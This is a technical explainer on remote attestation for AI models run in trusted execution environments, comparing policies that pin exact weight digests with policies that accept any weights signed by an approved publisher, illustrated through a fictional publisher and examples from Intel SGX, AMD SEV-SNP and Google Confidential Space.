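# Accepting AI models by approved signer instead of exact digest in remote attestation

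## How does a verifier decide whether to trust the model an attested service runs?

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another, over a network, which software it has loaded. The proof comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware-protected memory and processing that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. AMD and Intel build TEEs into server processors, and NVIDIA makes GPUs that work with them, so a company can run a large AI model on a rented machine without trusting the machine's owner.

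Users of such a service often care about the model as much as the code around it. Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and a customer who asks for a model by name normally has to trust the provider about which weights it runs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from TEEs, says a customer might instead get a silently quantized copy, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory, or a version that accepts less text at once.

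Attestation can replace the provider's claims with evidence, but someone still has to decide which weights are acceptable. Their rule may list exact files, or it may name a publisher and accept any model that publisher has signed. Both kinds of rule depend on digests, signatures and certificates.

### Digests, signatures and certificates

A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest, so a verifier can compare 32 bytes instead of hundreds of gigabytes. The comparison shows only whether two files are identical, so it can't distinguish a lightly rounded copy of the weights from a random file. A digest of the weights also guarantees nothing about how the model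 behaves. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes the same point about programs, repeating Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), who noted that a digest identifies a program but guarantees nothing about what the program does.

A digital signature ties a piece of data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Signing software computes a digest of the data and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, which proves only that somebody used the private key on exactly this data. If a thief copies the private key or gains temporary use of it, no mathematical check can distinguish the thief's signatures from the owner's.

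A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, such as a company or a chip. A verifier needs one because the key alone doesn't identify its holder. The issuer's key may have a certificate too, forming a chain that ends at a trust anchor, a key the verifier decided in advance to trust. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, shows the chain for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. AMD's root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies a signing key belonging to one chip. The chip derives that key from its own secret and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode, so a chip that reports a new firmware version signs with a new key and needs a new certificate.

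### One attestation from launch to release

Suppose a fictional publisher, Larkfield, trains a model called Heron. A hosting company runs Heron in a TEE, and a clinic wants to send it patient records to summarise. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines standard names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as the architecture for Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS).

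| RATS role | What the role does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The hosting company's protected virtual machine |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A checking service that the clinic runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The clinic's records system |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | AMD, as maker of the chip |
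| Reference value provider | Supplies known values for comparison | Larkfield for the weights, the server's developer for the code |

An entity can hold several roles, or share one role with other entities. Birkholz and colleagues use "endorsement" only for statements about the attester's own capabilities, such as AMD's certificate for a chip's signing key. In wider use, the word covers any signed statement by a third party about an artifact or machine, such as Larkfield's statement that a certain digest is its release 3.

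The sequence starts when the hosting company launches the virtual machine. AMD, in its SEV-SNP firmware specification, describes a launch in which the firmware opens a running digest, extends it each time the host puts data into the machine's memory, and finally stores the result as the machine's measurement. A measurement is a digest or other value that the protected environment records about what it loaded. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the rule for each page of memory in simplified form:

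`LD := Hash(LD || page || page metadata)`

Here LD is the launch digest and the double bar means joining the values end to end. Because every step hashes the previous result, leaving out a page, adding one or swapping two changes the final value. The hosting company loads the pages, but nobody has to trust it to load them correctly, because a wrong load shows up in the measurement.

The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Software inside the virtual machine asks the chip for an attestation report and hands over 512 bits of its own choosing for the report to carry. The chip adds the launch measurement and details of its firmware and configuration, then signs the whole. This signed report is the evidence. Edgeless Systems fills the 512 bits with a digest of the nonce together with the public key that the virtual machine uses for encrypted connections.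 The nonce stops the host from replaying last month's report. The connection key stops a different trick, in which the host forwards a genuine report from an honest machine while collecting the clinic's records on another. (A nonce dates the signature only. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values under it may be much older, as boot-time measurements always are.)

The verifier then appraises the evidence. It follows the certificates from the chip's key back to AMD's root, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the known reference values it holds. The verifier's owner writes an appraisal policy that sets how to compare them. RFC 9334 gives four examples of such checks: whether a value equals one reference value, falls in a range between two, belongs to a set of them, or agrees with another claim in the evidence. *RATS Endorsements*, an IETF draft (Thaler, Birkholz and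 Fossati, 2026), describes this step as comparing actual state with reference state. A machine has only one actual value for each claim at a given moment, but the reference state can hold a set of allowed or disallowed values.

A verifier can trust a reference value only as much as its source. If open-source server code has a reproducible build, anyone can rebuild it and compute the expected measurement independently. Published weights can also be downloaded and hashed by anyone. For secret weights, the clinic has to rely on Larkfield for the digest, and Imamura observes that a match then confirms only that something with this digest is running.

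Finally, the verifier issues its result, and the relying party applies its own policy before acting. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the attester collects the result from the verifier and can present it to any relying party, more than once if needed. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. In both models, the clinic's system sends no records until it has a satisfactory result.

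A relying party can release a decryption key instead of data. RFC 9334 includes the case of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model and hands over the key only after the device has passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a data-centre counterpart in which the model provider approves certain measurements and a key-release authority gives the model key to workloads whose evidence matches. Larkfield could protect Heron this way while the clinic runs its own check on the same machine. Their checks would differ because Larkfield's main worry is code that might leak the weights, while the clinic also wants to know which weights it is using.

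NVIDIA's list of threats that the arrangement does not stop includes a malicious workload image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, a compromised administrator of the key-release service, and physical attack. Imamura cites one such physical attack, TEE.fail, which targets the memory bus and extracts attestation signing keys from current platforms with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Anyone who holds such a key can forge evidence that even the strictest appraisal policy will not catch.

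### How the weights get into the evidence

The launch measurement covers what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, usually firmware, an operating-system kernel and some startup code. The virtual machine loads the model's weights from disk later, so the processor "does not measure them", according to Tinfoil's documentation. A verifier that checks only the launch measurement therefore learns which code is running but gets no direct evidence about the model.

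The processor measures the server code, which then has to measure the model's weights. RATS calls this general pattern layered attestation, in which each layer measures the next before starting it. Developers can set this up in two main ways.

The server can *report* a digest. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations (2026)* describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup, signs the digest along with the verifier's nonce, and reuses the digest for every later inference. On AMD hardware, the digest can go into the 512 bits that the guest supplies, hashed together with the nonce if necessary. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, can also record it in a register. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), a TDX machine has one register, MRTD, for its initial contents and four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) that software can extend while the machine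 runs. Extending a register hashes a new 48-byte value together with the old one, so software can add to the record but cannot erase from it. Because the final value depends on everything written to the register, a verifier needs a log of the separate entries to recompute that value and identify the weights' digest.

Alternatively, the operator can commit to a digest before launch. Tinfoil's tool does this by splitting the weights into 4 KB blocks, hashing each block, and combining the hashes in a tree until a single 32-byte root remains. A configuration file contains the root, and the kernel's startup command contains the digest of that file. The launch measurement covers the command, so it commits the operator to those weights before they are read from disk. The Linux kernel's dm-verity component then checks each block against the root on every read and returns an error if the block does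 not match.

Checking every read guards against a host that gives the server one file to hash and another to load. A server that hashes the file and then reads the disk again is vulnerable to this attack unless it keeps the bytes it hashed in protected memory. Tinfoil reports that loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks on. This slowdown occurs only when the model loads, normally once per server start. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to storage.

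When the server reports the weights' digest, the digest appears as a separate claim and the code measurement stays the same across model versions. With a commitment, every new version of the weights changes the launch measurement, and the verifier needs the configuration file or a published list of expected measurements to identify the model. The TEE can also enforce the check itself. In *Attestable Audits (2025)*, a design for running safety benchmarks on confidential models, the TEE compares the loaded model's hash with the expected one and aborts if they differ.

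In every variant, the verifier has to accept the code before it can trust any claim about the weights. Imamura states explicitly that the verifier trusts the reported weight digest because it trusts the server that computed it. A modified server could load any model and report Heron's digest. A policy about models therefore always depends on a policy about code, even when different people set the two policies.

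### Five digests and a list

Larkfield releases four successive versions of Heron, whose weights have digests d1, d2, d3 and d4. It later discovers that version 2 can be made to repeat fragments of its training data, and withdraws it. A thief then gains access to Larkfield's signing system and signs the weights of a malicious model with digest d5, so the signature on d5 is valid. The server code stays the same throughout, and the clinic's verifier already accepts its measurement.

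The simplest policy for the weights is digest pinning, which accepts only artifacts whose exact digests are on a list. In RFC 9334's terms, the verifier checks whether an artifact's digest is in a set of reference values. Suppose the clinic wrote its list after the third release and revised it once, after version 4 had come out and version 2 was gone.

| Weights in the evidence | Status | First list: d1, d2, d3 | Revised list: d1, d3, d4 |
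|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | Genuine | Accept | Accept |
| d2 | Genuine, later withdrawn | Accept | Reject |
| d3 | Genuine | Accept | Accept |
| d4 | Genuine, newest | Reject | Accept |
| d5 | Malicious, validly signed | Reject | Reject |

The first list causes two problems once it is out of date. It rejects d4, so if the hosting company upgrades on release day, the clinic loses its service until somebody edits the list. It also still accepts d2 after version 2 has been withdrawn, so a careless or hostile host could keep running that version, or go back to it, and still produce genuine, fresh evidence. Editing the list may not fix this at once, because under the passport model a host that obtained a favourable result for d2 before the edit can keep presenting it until it expires.

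The list rejects d5 even if no one has noticed the theft, because the decision doesn't depend on Larkfield's signature. That holds only while the clinic has an independent reason for each entry, such as its own tests of the model. If its staff copy new digests from whatever Larkfield signs, the thief can get d5 onto the list by signing it, and the only protection is the delay before staff copy the digest. A policy that accepts Larkfield's signature directly would remove that delay for both d4 and d5.

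## What changes when the policy names a signer instead of a digest?

The clinic could discard its list of digests, keep Larkfield's public key, and accept any weights with a valid Larkfield signature. This policy is called signer allow-listing, and the idea is much older than TEEs. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992) describes two ways a machine can decide which operating system to boot. It can store the digests of trustworthy programs, or it can store the public key of whoever signs certificates for those digests.

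### The two rules

Write w for a model's weights and H(w) for their digest. Digest pinning uses a set D of digests:

`accept w if H(w) is in D`

Signer allow-listing uses a set S of signers:

`accept w if a valid signature by a member of S covers H(w)`

To compare them, let E(t) be the set of all digests that members of S have signed by time t. The second rule then becomes:

`accept w at time t if H(w) is in E(t)`

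Under both rules, the protected machine has to measure the weights, and the verifier has to find the digest in a set. The rules differ in who controls that set. D changes only when the verifier's owner edits it. E(t) gains a member whenever a listed signer signs something new, whether or not the verifier's owner hears about it. It also never loses a member, because an old signature stays mathematically valid and anyone can keep a copy.

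With Larkfield as the only signer, E(t) grows from {d1} to {d1, d2, d3, d4} as the releases come out. The thief's signature then adds d5. The bare signer rule therefore accepts all five digests, including the withdrawn d2. It would also accept a small test model that Larkfield had signed with the same key, so a usable policy needs further limits.

The policy can list a signer other than the model's publisher. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) describes signed review certificates from a developer's own staff, outside reviewers with special access, or the wider community. A program can also provide the assurance. In *Attestable Audits*, a TEE quantizes a model itself and attests that the resulting digest belongs to a quantized version of the original.

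### What the change saves

Suppose 40 relying parties use Heron, each running its own verifier, and Larkfield releases 12 versions a year. Pinning digests requires 40 × 12 = 480 policy edits a year. Under a signer rule, Larkfield signs the 12 releases and each relying party enters Larkfield's key once. Routine releases then require no policy edits.

A shared verifier, or a shared list that all 40 relying parties download, would cut the 480 edits to 12. But the relying parties would have to authenticate the list, most likely by checking its maintainer's signature. That amounts to a signer rule, although the maintainer can remove an entry from the next edition.

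The delay may matter more than the labour. If each relying party has a 95% chance of making its edit within a week, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. The hosting company would usually have to run both versions at once, or keep every customer on the old one until the slowest has made the edit.

This is a serious problem when the new version fixes a security flaw. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) notes that cloud services often update their code every week, and argues that providers can't realistically hold back security patches until every user has reviewed them. With weekly releases, the 40 relying parties would make 2,080 edits a year.

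Maintaining a list of digests is even more work for a whole operating system. Ramasubramanian (2019), in *KEYS*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, described the alternative to trusting signers as a list of hashes for every version of every program on a company's machines. Model weights require less work, since a model can have a single digest and publishers usually release new weights less often than service operators release new code. Naming a signer therefore saves less work for models, although quantized copies increase the saving. If Larkfield published each version of Heron at three levels of quantization, pinning all of them would take 1,440 edits.

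Exact digests can also lock people out of their own data. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that if a machine can decrypt data only in one exact software configuration, an ordinary patch makes that data inaccessible. They also expected verifiers to approve a few mainstream configurations and ignore the rest, because nobody can evaluate them all. They proposed that trusted third parties certify the properties of a configuration, such as whether it keeps processes separate. Larkfield's signature on a release provides less assurance than such a certificate, since it may show only that the weights came from Larkfield.

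### What the relying party gives up

With pinning, the clinic can run version 4 on its own test records before adding d4 to the list. With a signer rule, the first patient record after an upgrade may go to weights that nobody at the clinic has tried. The new version could be genuine and still write worse summaries. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness.

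Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues think that users of cloud services lose little when a policy names a signer instead of a digest, because reviewers miss critical flaws in code for years and few users could review it themselves. This argument is convincing for server code, but less so for a clinic's acceptance test, which only has to show that the new version does one job about as well as the old one.

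Google makes the stronger claim that naming a signer's key instead of a digest causes no loss of security, because "the trust boundaries remain the same". The claim appears in a tutorial for Confidential Space, Google's service for running container images (packaged programs) in TEEs, so the example concerns code, not weights. In the tutorial, one bank writes a program, and a second bank, which owns the customer data, audits each version and signs it with its own key.

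The argument mostly holds for those two banks. The data's owner still approves every version, but now by signing it instead of editing a list. The argument would fail if the owner listed the other bank's key, because the program's author could then approve its own updates. Even the auditing bank takes on some new risk, since someone could steal its key and it can no longer cancel an approval by deleting a line from its list.

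A signer rule also removes a defence against the publisher. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, that prepares a malicious version of a service for one targeted user and signs it as a security update. The attestation and signature are genuine, and the user sees nothing unusual in the responses. Their example is server code that secretly forwards conversations. Altered weights couldn't open a network connection on their own, but they could make the model leave things out of a summary. A clinic that lists Larkfield as a signer would accept the malicious version, which a clinic that pins digests it has tested would reject.

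A policy that names a signer can accept a harmful model even if the publisher is honest. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, observe that a signature on a software package is evidence of who signed it, but not of the conditions under which they signed. An attacker may have taken over the signer's account or the login provider that vouches for it, or tampered with the signing tool so that it signs more than its user intended. A signature on model weights has the same limitation.

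Finally, under a signer rule, acceptance no longer shows the clinic which model answered, only that Larkfield had signed it. If the clinic's list contains only d3, every accepted response came from version 3. Tinfoil points out that this works even when the weights are secret, because users can confirm that they get the same model each time without seeing it.

The clinic can recover the answer by keeping records. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under regulatory supervision, hashes the weights once per run and binds each input and output to that hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request. Records like these would let the clinic establish that version 3 wrote a summary in March and version 4 wrote one in April, but they wouldn't prevent the change or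 provide advance notice of it.

### Where the signature check happens

Either the protected machine or the verifier can check the signature. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* describes both arrangements for programs. A machine can report a program's digest and let the receiver match it to a name, or it can check the certificate itself and report only the name. In the second case, the machine doesn't need to pass on the certificate, because anyone who relies on it to run the program must already trust it to report correctly which program it is running.

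For a model, the first possibility is a loader inside the TEE that reads the weights into protected memory, hashes them, verifies the signature against its own list of signers, and refuses to start the model if the check fails. CoSAI recommends a check at about this point, just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. If the check ran earlier, the host could alter the disk before the model was loaded.

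The security of this arrangement depends on the list of signers. If the list is in an ordinary configuration file, the host can add its own key, sign any model, and still produce evidence that matches the approved loader. The machine therefore has to measure the list as well as the code. Tinfoil does this for the router that passes requests to its model servers. The router's measured code specifies which software repository to trust for each model, so Tinfoil can't change that choice without publishing a new router release. In Ramasubramanian's proposal, the kernel records its trusted keys in the measurement log, so that an attestation service can compare them with the keys it expects.

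Alternatively, the TEE can report the digest, and the verifier can look up an endorsement that covers it. The hosting company can send the endorsement with the evidence, or the verifier can fetch it from Larkfield. The route hardly matters, because nobody along the way can forge the signature, and a host that withholds the endorsement only gets its own machine rejected.

In a 2019 discussion of these arrangements among kernel developers, Mimi Zohar, who maintains the kernel's integrity-measurement code, told Ramasubramanian that the log could already include each file's signature, so an attestation server needed only a set of trusted keys. Ramasubramanian replied that the server would also need the hash of every version of every file. But the server doesn't have to keep a list of those hashes. By Ramasubramanian's own description, the log also records file hashes, so the server can take each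 one from the evidence.

Zohar also objected that measuring the trusted keys would let servers turn away owners who sign and run their own software. The same concern applies to models. If a hospital fine-tunes Heron, the new weights have a new digest and no signature from Larkfield, and each relying party has to decide whether to add the hospital's key.

| | Loader in the TEE checks | Verifier checks |
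|---|---|---|
| What the TEE's code must do correctly | Hash the weights, verify the signature and enforce the result | Hash the weights and report the digest |
| What the evidence must cover | The code and its list of signers | The code and the weights' digest |
| What the relying party can learn | That a listed signer approved the weights | The digest, the signer and the contents of the endorsement |
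| How to remove a signer | Install a new measured list, usually with a restart | Edit the verifier's policy |
| When a withdrawal takes effect | At the next load, if the notice gets through | At the next appraisal |

In the last row, the verifier has the advantage because the host controls the TEE's network and disk and can keep a withdrawal notice from the loader. A machine that loaded version 2 before the withdrawal will also keep running it. A service can use both checks by having the loader refuse unsigned weights and report the digest for the verifier to examine.

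When the operator commits to the weights before launch, each new version produces a new launch measurement, which the verifier can't recognise from a signature on the weights alone. Tinfoil handles this with an automated workflow that takes the hashes of the firmware, the machine image and the weights from one public configuration file and produces a release with the expected measurements. Approving the release therefore approves the code and weights together.

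### A complete decision procedure

The following procedure places the check in the verifier. It rejects the model if any requirement fails or any input is missing.

```
decide(evidence, endorsement, requested_model, policy):

  require evidence is genuine, contains our nonce,
          and shows server code that policy accepts
  d := weights digest measured by that code

  signer := endorsement.signer
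  require policy allows signer for requested_model
  require signature on endorsement is valid under
          the key that policy trusts for signer
  require endorsement.digest = d
  require endorsement.model  = requested_model

  require a trusted log contains endorsement
  require d is absent from the current withdrawal list
  require signer is absent from the current revocation list

  return ACCEPT, d, endorsement.version, signer
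```

The key has to come from the policy, either directly or through a certificate chain, because anyone can generate a key and label it "Larkfield". Comparing the two digests prevents the host from running one model while presenting a valid endorsement for another. Checking the model's name prevents the host from substituting a cheaper model that Larkfield has also signed.

The log entry makes the approval public, which gives Larkfield and outside auditors a chance to notice an unexpected signature, but it doesn't make the weights safer.

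The withdrawal and revocation checks let the accepted set shrink. If W(t) is the set of withdrawn digests, the verifier accepts at most the members of E(t) that are not in W(t). Ramasubramanian proposed something similar when reviewers objected that a file signed with a trusted key isn't necessarily a trusted file. The attestation service would keep a short list of bad hashes alongside its list of good keys. Most releases never need an entry on the bad list, so maintaining that list should take much less work than listing every good digest.

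Both lists have to be current. Otherwise a host could supply last year's withdrawal list, which doesn't mention version 2. The verifier should check each list's signature and date, and reject the model if either list is too old. Tinfoil applies a default limit of seven days to its proofs of freshness, which are still in beta. With the same limit on the withdrawal list, a host could keep using d2 for up to a week after Larkfield withdrew it. A shorter limit shortens that period, but then a brief failure at the list's publisher can stop the service for everyone.

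Of Larkfield's five digests, the procedure accepts d1, d3 and d4 and rejects d2. It also accepts d5 if the thief has named the model as Heron and logged the endorsement. It keeps accepting d5 until somebody notices the theft and the lists change. To limit the reuse of old results under the passport model, the verifier should make each result expire no later than the withdrawal and revocation lists it used.

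## Which attestation systems already accept signers, and what limits do they add?

Intel, AMD, Google and Microsoft provide attestation systems in which a policy can name a signer. The signatures cover code, which may be part of a program, the initial contents of a virtual machine, or a container image. These systems are still useful examples for a policy about model weights, because each adds limits beyond the signer's key, such as a product name or a minimum version.

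### Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect one part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. An enclave's evidence includes two digests. MRENCLAVE covers the code and data that the processor loaded as it built the enclave. MRSIGNER is a digest of the developer's public signing key. A new release changes MRENCLAVE, but MRSIGNER stays the same until the developer changes keys.

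Before an enclave starts, the processor checks a record that the developer has signed. The record contains the expected MRENCLAVE, a product ID and a security version number (SVN). The developer raises the SVN after fixing a security flaw. If the signature is invalid or the actual MRENCLAVE differs, the processor refuses to start the enclave. The machine's owner can permit any signing key, so the verifier still has to decide which signers to accept.

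Intel runs a verifier called Intel Trust Authority. Intel's *Policy builder tool* (2024) documents a program that turns a short list of required values into Rego, the language in which this verifier reads policies. The example policy requires one exact MRENCLAVE as well as one MRSIGNER, so it pins a digest. Deleting the MRENCLAVE line leaves a signer rule with three limits:

```
"sgx_mrsigner":      "83d7...ce9e"
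"sgx_isvprodid":     1
"sgx_isvsvn_min":    2
"sgx_is_debuggable": false
```

Suppose Larkfield writes its own server code and assigns product ID 1 to the Heron server and product ID 2 to an internal test tool. This policy accepts the server at SVN 2 or higher. It rejects the server at SVN 1, the test tool at any SVN, and any enclave in debug mode, which would let the host read the enclave's memory. It still accepts a malicious server that a thief has signed with Larkfield's key, because the signer also chooses the product ID and the SVN.

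For the same reason, a policy can rely on the product ID and SVN only if it also checks the signer. Both numbers are in the signed record, and MRENCLAVE doesn't cover them, so anyone could take an old, flawed enclave, sign it with a new key and set its SVN to 99. Without the MRSIGNER line, the policy above would accept that enclave if its product ID was 1.

The short format also works poorly with several signers, because it accepts a list of MRSIGNER values but only one product ID. If the clinic listed Larkfield and another publisher, it would have to apply one product ID and one minimum SVN to two companies that number their products independently. Intel tells users to write more complex policies directly in Rego.

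Microsoft uses the same fields to control the release of decryption keys on its Azure cloud. One of its example policies accepts results from a named attestation service and requires a particular MRSIGNER, a particular MRENCLAVE and an SVN greater than 1. So this example, too, pins the code and uses the signer as an additional check.

For TDX, Intel's newer technology for whole virtual machines, the policy tool has no field for the virtual machine's signer. The only TDX signer field, `tdx_mrsignerseam`, identifies who signed the Intel-supplied module that manages the virtual machines. A signer rule for the customer's own software therefore has to come from a layer above the hardware.

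### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's hardware does let a signer approve a whole virtual machine. When the host finishes a launch, it can give the firmware an identity block (ID block), a 96-byte record that the virtual machine's owner has signed. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines these fields:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | 48 bytes | The expected measurement of the virtual machine |
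| Family ID | 16 bytes | An identifier of the owner's choice, such as a product |
| Image ID | 16 bytes | Another identifier of the owner's choice, such as a variant |
| Format version | 4 bytes | The version of the ID block format |
| Guest SVN | 4 bytes | The owner's security version number |
| Guest policy | 8 bytes | Launch settings, such as a ban on debugging |

The firmware compares the launch digest with the one it has just computed, compares the guest policy with the settings in force, and verifies the signature. If any check fails, the launch fails. Otherwise, the firmware stores a SHA-384 digest of the public key, called the ID key digest, which appears in every later attestation report.

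A policy for Larkfield's server could then read:

```
require id_key_digest = Larkfield's key digest
require family_id     = heron_server
require guest_svn    >= 3
```

The verifier has to run all these tests itself, because the ID block is optional and the firmware accepts one signed with any key. A hostile host could modify the virtual machine and sign a matching block with a newly generated key. The launch would succeed, but the report would contain the digest of the host's key instead of Larkfield's. The firmware does not interpret the family and image IDs. Secret Network, which runs workloads in protected virtual machines, uses the family ID to record the machine's type and size, and the guest SVN to prevent rollback to an older image.

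The launch digest also covers the starting state of each virtual processor, so a machine with eight processors has a different digest from one with 16, even if they run the same software. Larkfield would need a separate ID block for each processor count, but the relying party's policy could stay the same.

#### When a cloud provider changes its key

On Azure, Microsoft signs the ID block with a private key that it keeps. Anjuna sells software for running confidential containers, and its *Attestation verification configuration* describes a verifier that holds a list of trusted Azure ID key digests. When Azure adopts a new key, genuine machines start to report a digest that isn't on the list. Anjuna adds the new digest in its next release, warns customers of coming changes, and provides a command for adding the digest without an upgrade.

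A signer rule still requires policy edits, but when a key changes rather than at each release. If an edit comes too late, the verifier rejects a legitimate machine, as it would with digest pinning. The old key's digest also has to stay on the list while any machine launched under that key is still running, and removing it afterwards is a separate job. Anjuna's command adds to the digests that came with the software and doesn't replace them, so an administrator can't use it to remove one of those keys if it is stolen.

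In AMD's design, an owner can use a second key, the author key, to sign the ID key, and the report then contains digests of both. A policy that lists only the author key keeps working when the owner replaces the ID key. But the author key's signature on an old ID key stays valid, so if that ID key is stolen, the verifier would have to reject it by its digest.

Google uses a similar two-level arrangement for its virtual machines' firmware. According to *gce-tcb-verifier*, developer deeglaze's account of the signing tools, a long-lived root key certifies short-lived keys that sign the firmware's reference measurements, and Google changes the short-lived key at nearly every release. A policy therefore has to name the root key, because one that named a short-lived key would need about as many edits as a list of digests.

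A relying party that accepts Azure's ID key lets Microsoft decide which launch images are acceptable, although one purpose of a TEE is to avoid trusting the machine's operator. A signature from that key can identify a genuine Azure launch image, but the relying party must check the customer's own software separately.

#### A signing key that works as a pin

An ID key digest doesn't always identify a signer. Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, a product for running confidential containers, needed valid ID blocks without asking customers to trust its own key. It describes a solution that produces a public key with no known private key.

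An ECDSA signature, the kind in use here, is a pair of numbers (r, s). Normally the signer computes the pair from a private key. But someone who chooses r and s in advance can instead calculate a public key Q that makes the signature valid:

`Q = r⁻¹(sR − eG)`

Here e is the digest of the message, G is a fixed point on the elliptic curve, and R is a point on the curve whose x-coordinate is r. The inverse is modulo the number of points that G generates. Contrast always uses (r, s) = (2, 1) and takes e from the ID block. The calculation gives two valid keys, and Contrast uses the smaller one.

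Nobody knows the private key, so nobody can use it to sign a different ID block. Each combination of launch digest and guest policy therefore gets its own public key, and an attestation policy that lists the digest of that key accepts only that combination. The field normally identifies a signer, but here it pins the launch digest.

### Google Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space has supported signed container images since November 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*. The signature check happens outside the hardware, so it works the same way on AMD and Intel processors.

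The data's owner or an auditor signs the image with Cosign, a common container-signing tool, and uploads the signature to a repository. The operator starts the virtual machine with settings that name the image and the repositories to search for signatures. Confidential Space fetches the signatures and sends them to the attestation verifier. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the signed payload includes the image's digest. The verifier can therefore check that a signature belongs to the running image. It puts the valid signatures into a signed token, along with its other results. The data owner's access policy grants access to the data if the token meets its conditions.

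In Google's tutorial with the two banks, the bank that owns the customer data sets an access condition for the program that the other bank writes and operates. In simplified form, it is:

```
1  swname = "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
2  and "STABLE" is in support_attributes
3  and the operator's account is in google_service_accounts
4  and some image signature has
      algorithm = ECDSA_P256_SHA256
      key_id    = fingerprint of the owner's public key
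```

**Line 1** requires Google's Confidential Space operating-system image, which starts the container. This check isn't enough to protect the data, because Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the same value for production and debug images.

**Line 2** excludes debug images, which have no support attributes, and limits the image's age. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, Google supports a STABLE image for about six months and may remove the attribute early if it finds a critical vulnerability. From 1 April 2027, Google will also remove the attribute when the six months end. The accepted set can therefore shrink even if the data's owner changes nothing, and the owner relies on Google to withdraw bad versions. The stricter LATEST attribute lasts only about a month. Google advises against it for long-running work because the machine refreshes its token every hour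 and can fail when a newer image appears.

**Line 3** requires the program to run under a particular account belonging to the bank that operates the program. Someone who obtained an approved image couldn't get the data by running it under a different account.

**Line 4** is the signer rule. The key's fingerprint is the SHA-256 digest of the public key. If the condition lists several fingerprints, a signature from any one of the matching keys is enough.

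The signature proves little by itself, so an error in line 2 can expose the data. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review done for Google, found no major vulnerabilities in the service's design or implementation. It did warn about access policies for data on Amazon's cloud, AWS, that leave out the STABLE test. Under such a policy, an operator could run the approved container, with its genuine signature, on a debug image, log in to the machine, and copy out the token that gives access to the data.

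The signer also approves some settings stored in the container image. Google Cloud's *Create and customize workloads* lists labels that let an image's author control whether the operator can change the program's command, set environment variables, or redirect its output to a log. A pinned digest fixes these labels, but under a signer rule a new image can loosen any of the restrictions, so the auditor has to check the labels before each signature.

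According to the tutorial, the feature doesn't support Cosign's keyless signing, which identifies the signer by an account or workflow instead of a lasting key. This still appears to be true, since Google's list of assertions for access policies identified signers only by public key fingerprint in December 2026, and the release notes through June 2026 don't mention keyless support.

### Does Google's signer rule cause "no security regression"?

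Whether Google's claim is true depends on what the key signs. A current list of digests accepts exactly the images that the data's owner would approve today, while the signer rule accepts every image that the key has ever signed. The two policies are equally strict only if those sets of images are the same.

In the tutorial, the data's owner is a bank that signs only images it has audited, so the signed images are initially the same as the images it approves. The two sets stay the same if the bank uses the key for nothing else, never withdraws its approval of an image, and protects the key at least as well as it protects the access policy.

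First, a **reused key** breaks the equality. The tutorial's program counts the customers in a given city. Suppose the bank uses the same key to sign a second program, which the same partner wrote for a less sensitive dataset and which prints complete records. The access condition doesn't specify a product, so the partner can run the second program on the customer data. Intel's product ID would prevent this mistake if the bank gave the two programs different IDs. In Confidential Space, the simplest remedy is to use a separate key for each dataset.

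If the bank signs version 1 of the program, discovers that it leaks data, and signs a corrected version 2, the operator can go back to the **old image** and the condition will still accept it. The STABLE test doesn't prevent this because it applies to Google's operating-system image, not to the container. Deleting the old signature doesn't reliably prevent it either, because the operator chooses which repositories to search and could have kept a copy. The bank has to exclude version 1 by its digest, or stop accepting the key and sign the good images again with a new one. On AWS, the bank can't check the digest in the same token as the key, because Google Cloud puts either image digests or signature keys into AWS tokens, never both. A relying party there also can't use the token to record which signed image it trusted.

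A thief with a **stolen key** can sign new images that the access policy will accept, a risk that doesn't exist under digest pinning. The size of the added risk depends on where the bank keeps the key. The tutorial creates one in Google's key-management service, in the same project as the access policy. An attacker who took over that project could sign an image, but could also edit the policy, which would defeat digest pinning too. The tutorial also allows the key to be stored as a file on a computer. A thief who copies that file can keep signing images without changing the access policy, so the bank wouldn't detect the theft by checking the policy for changes.

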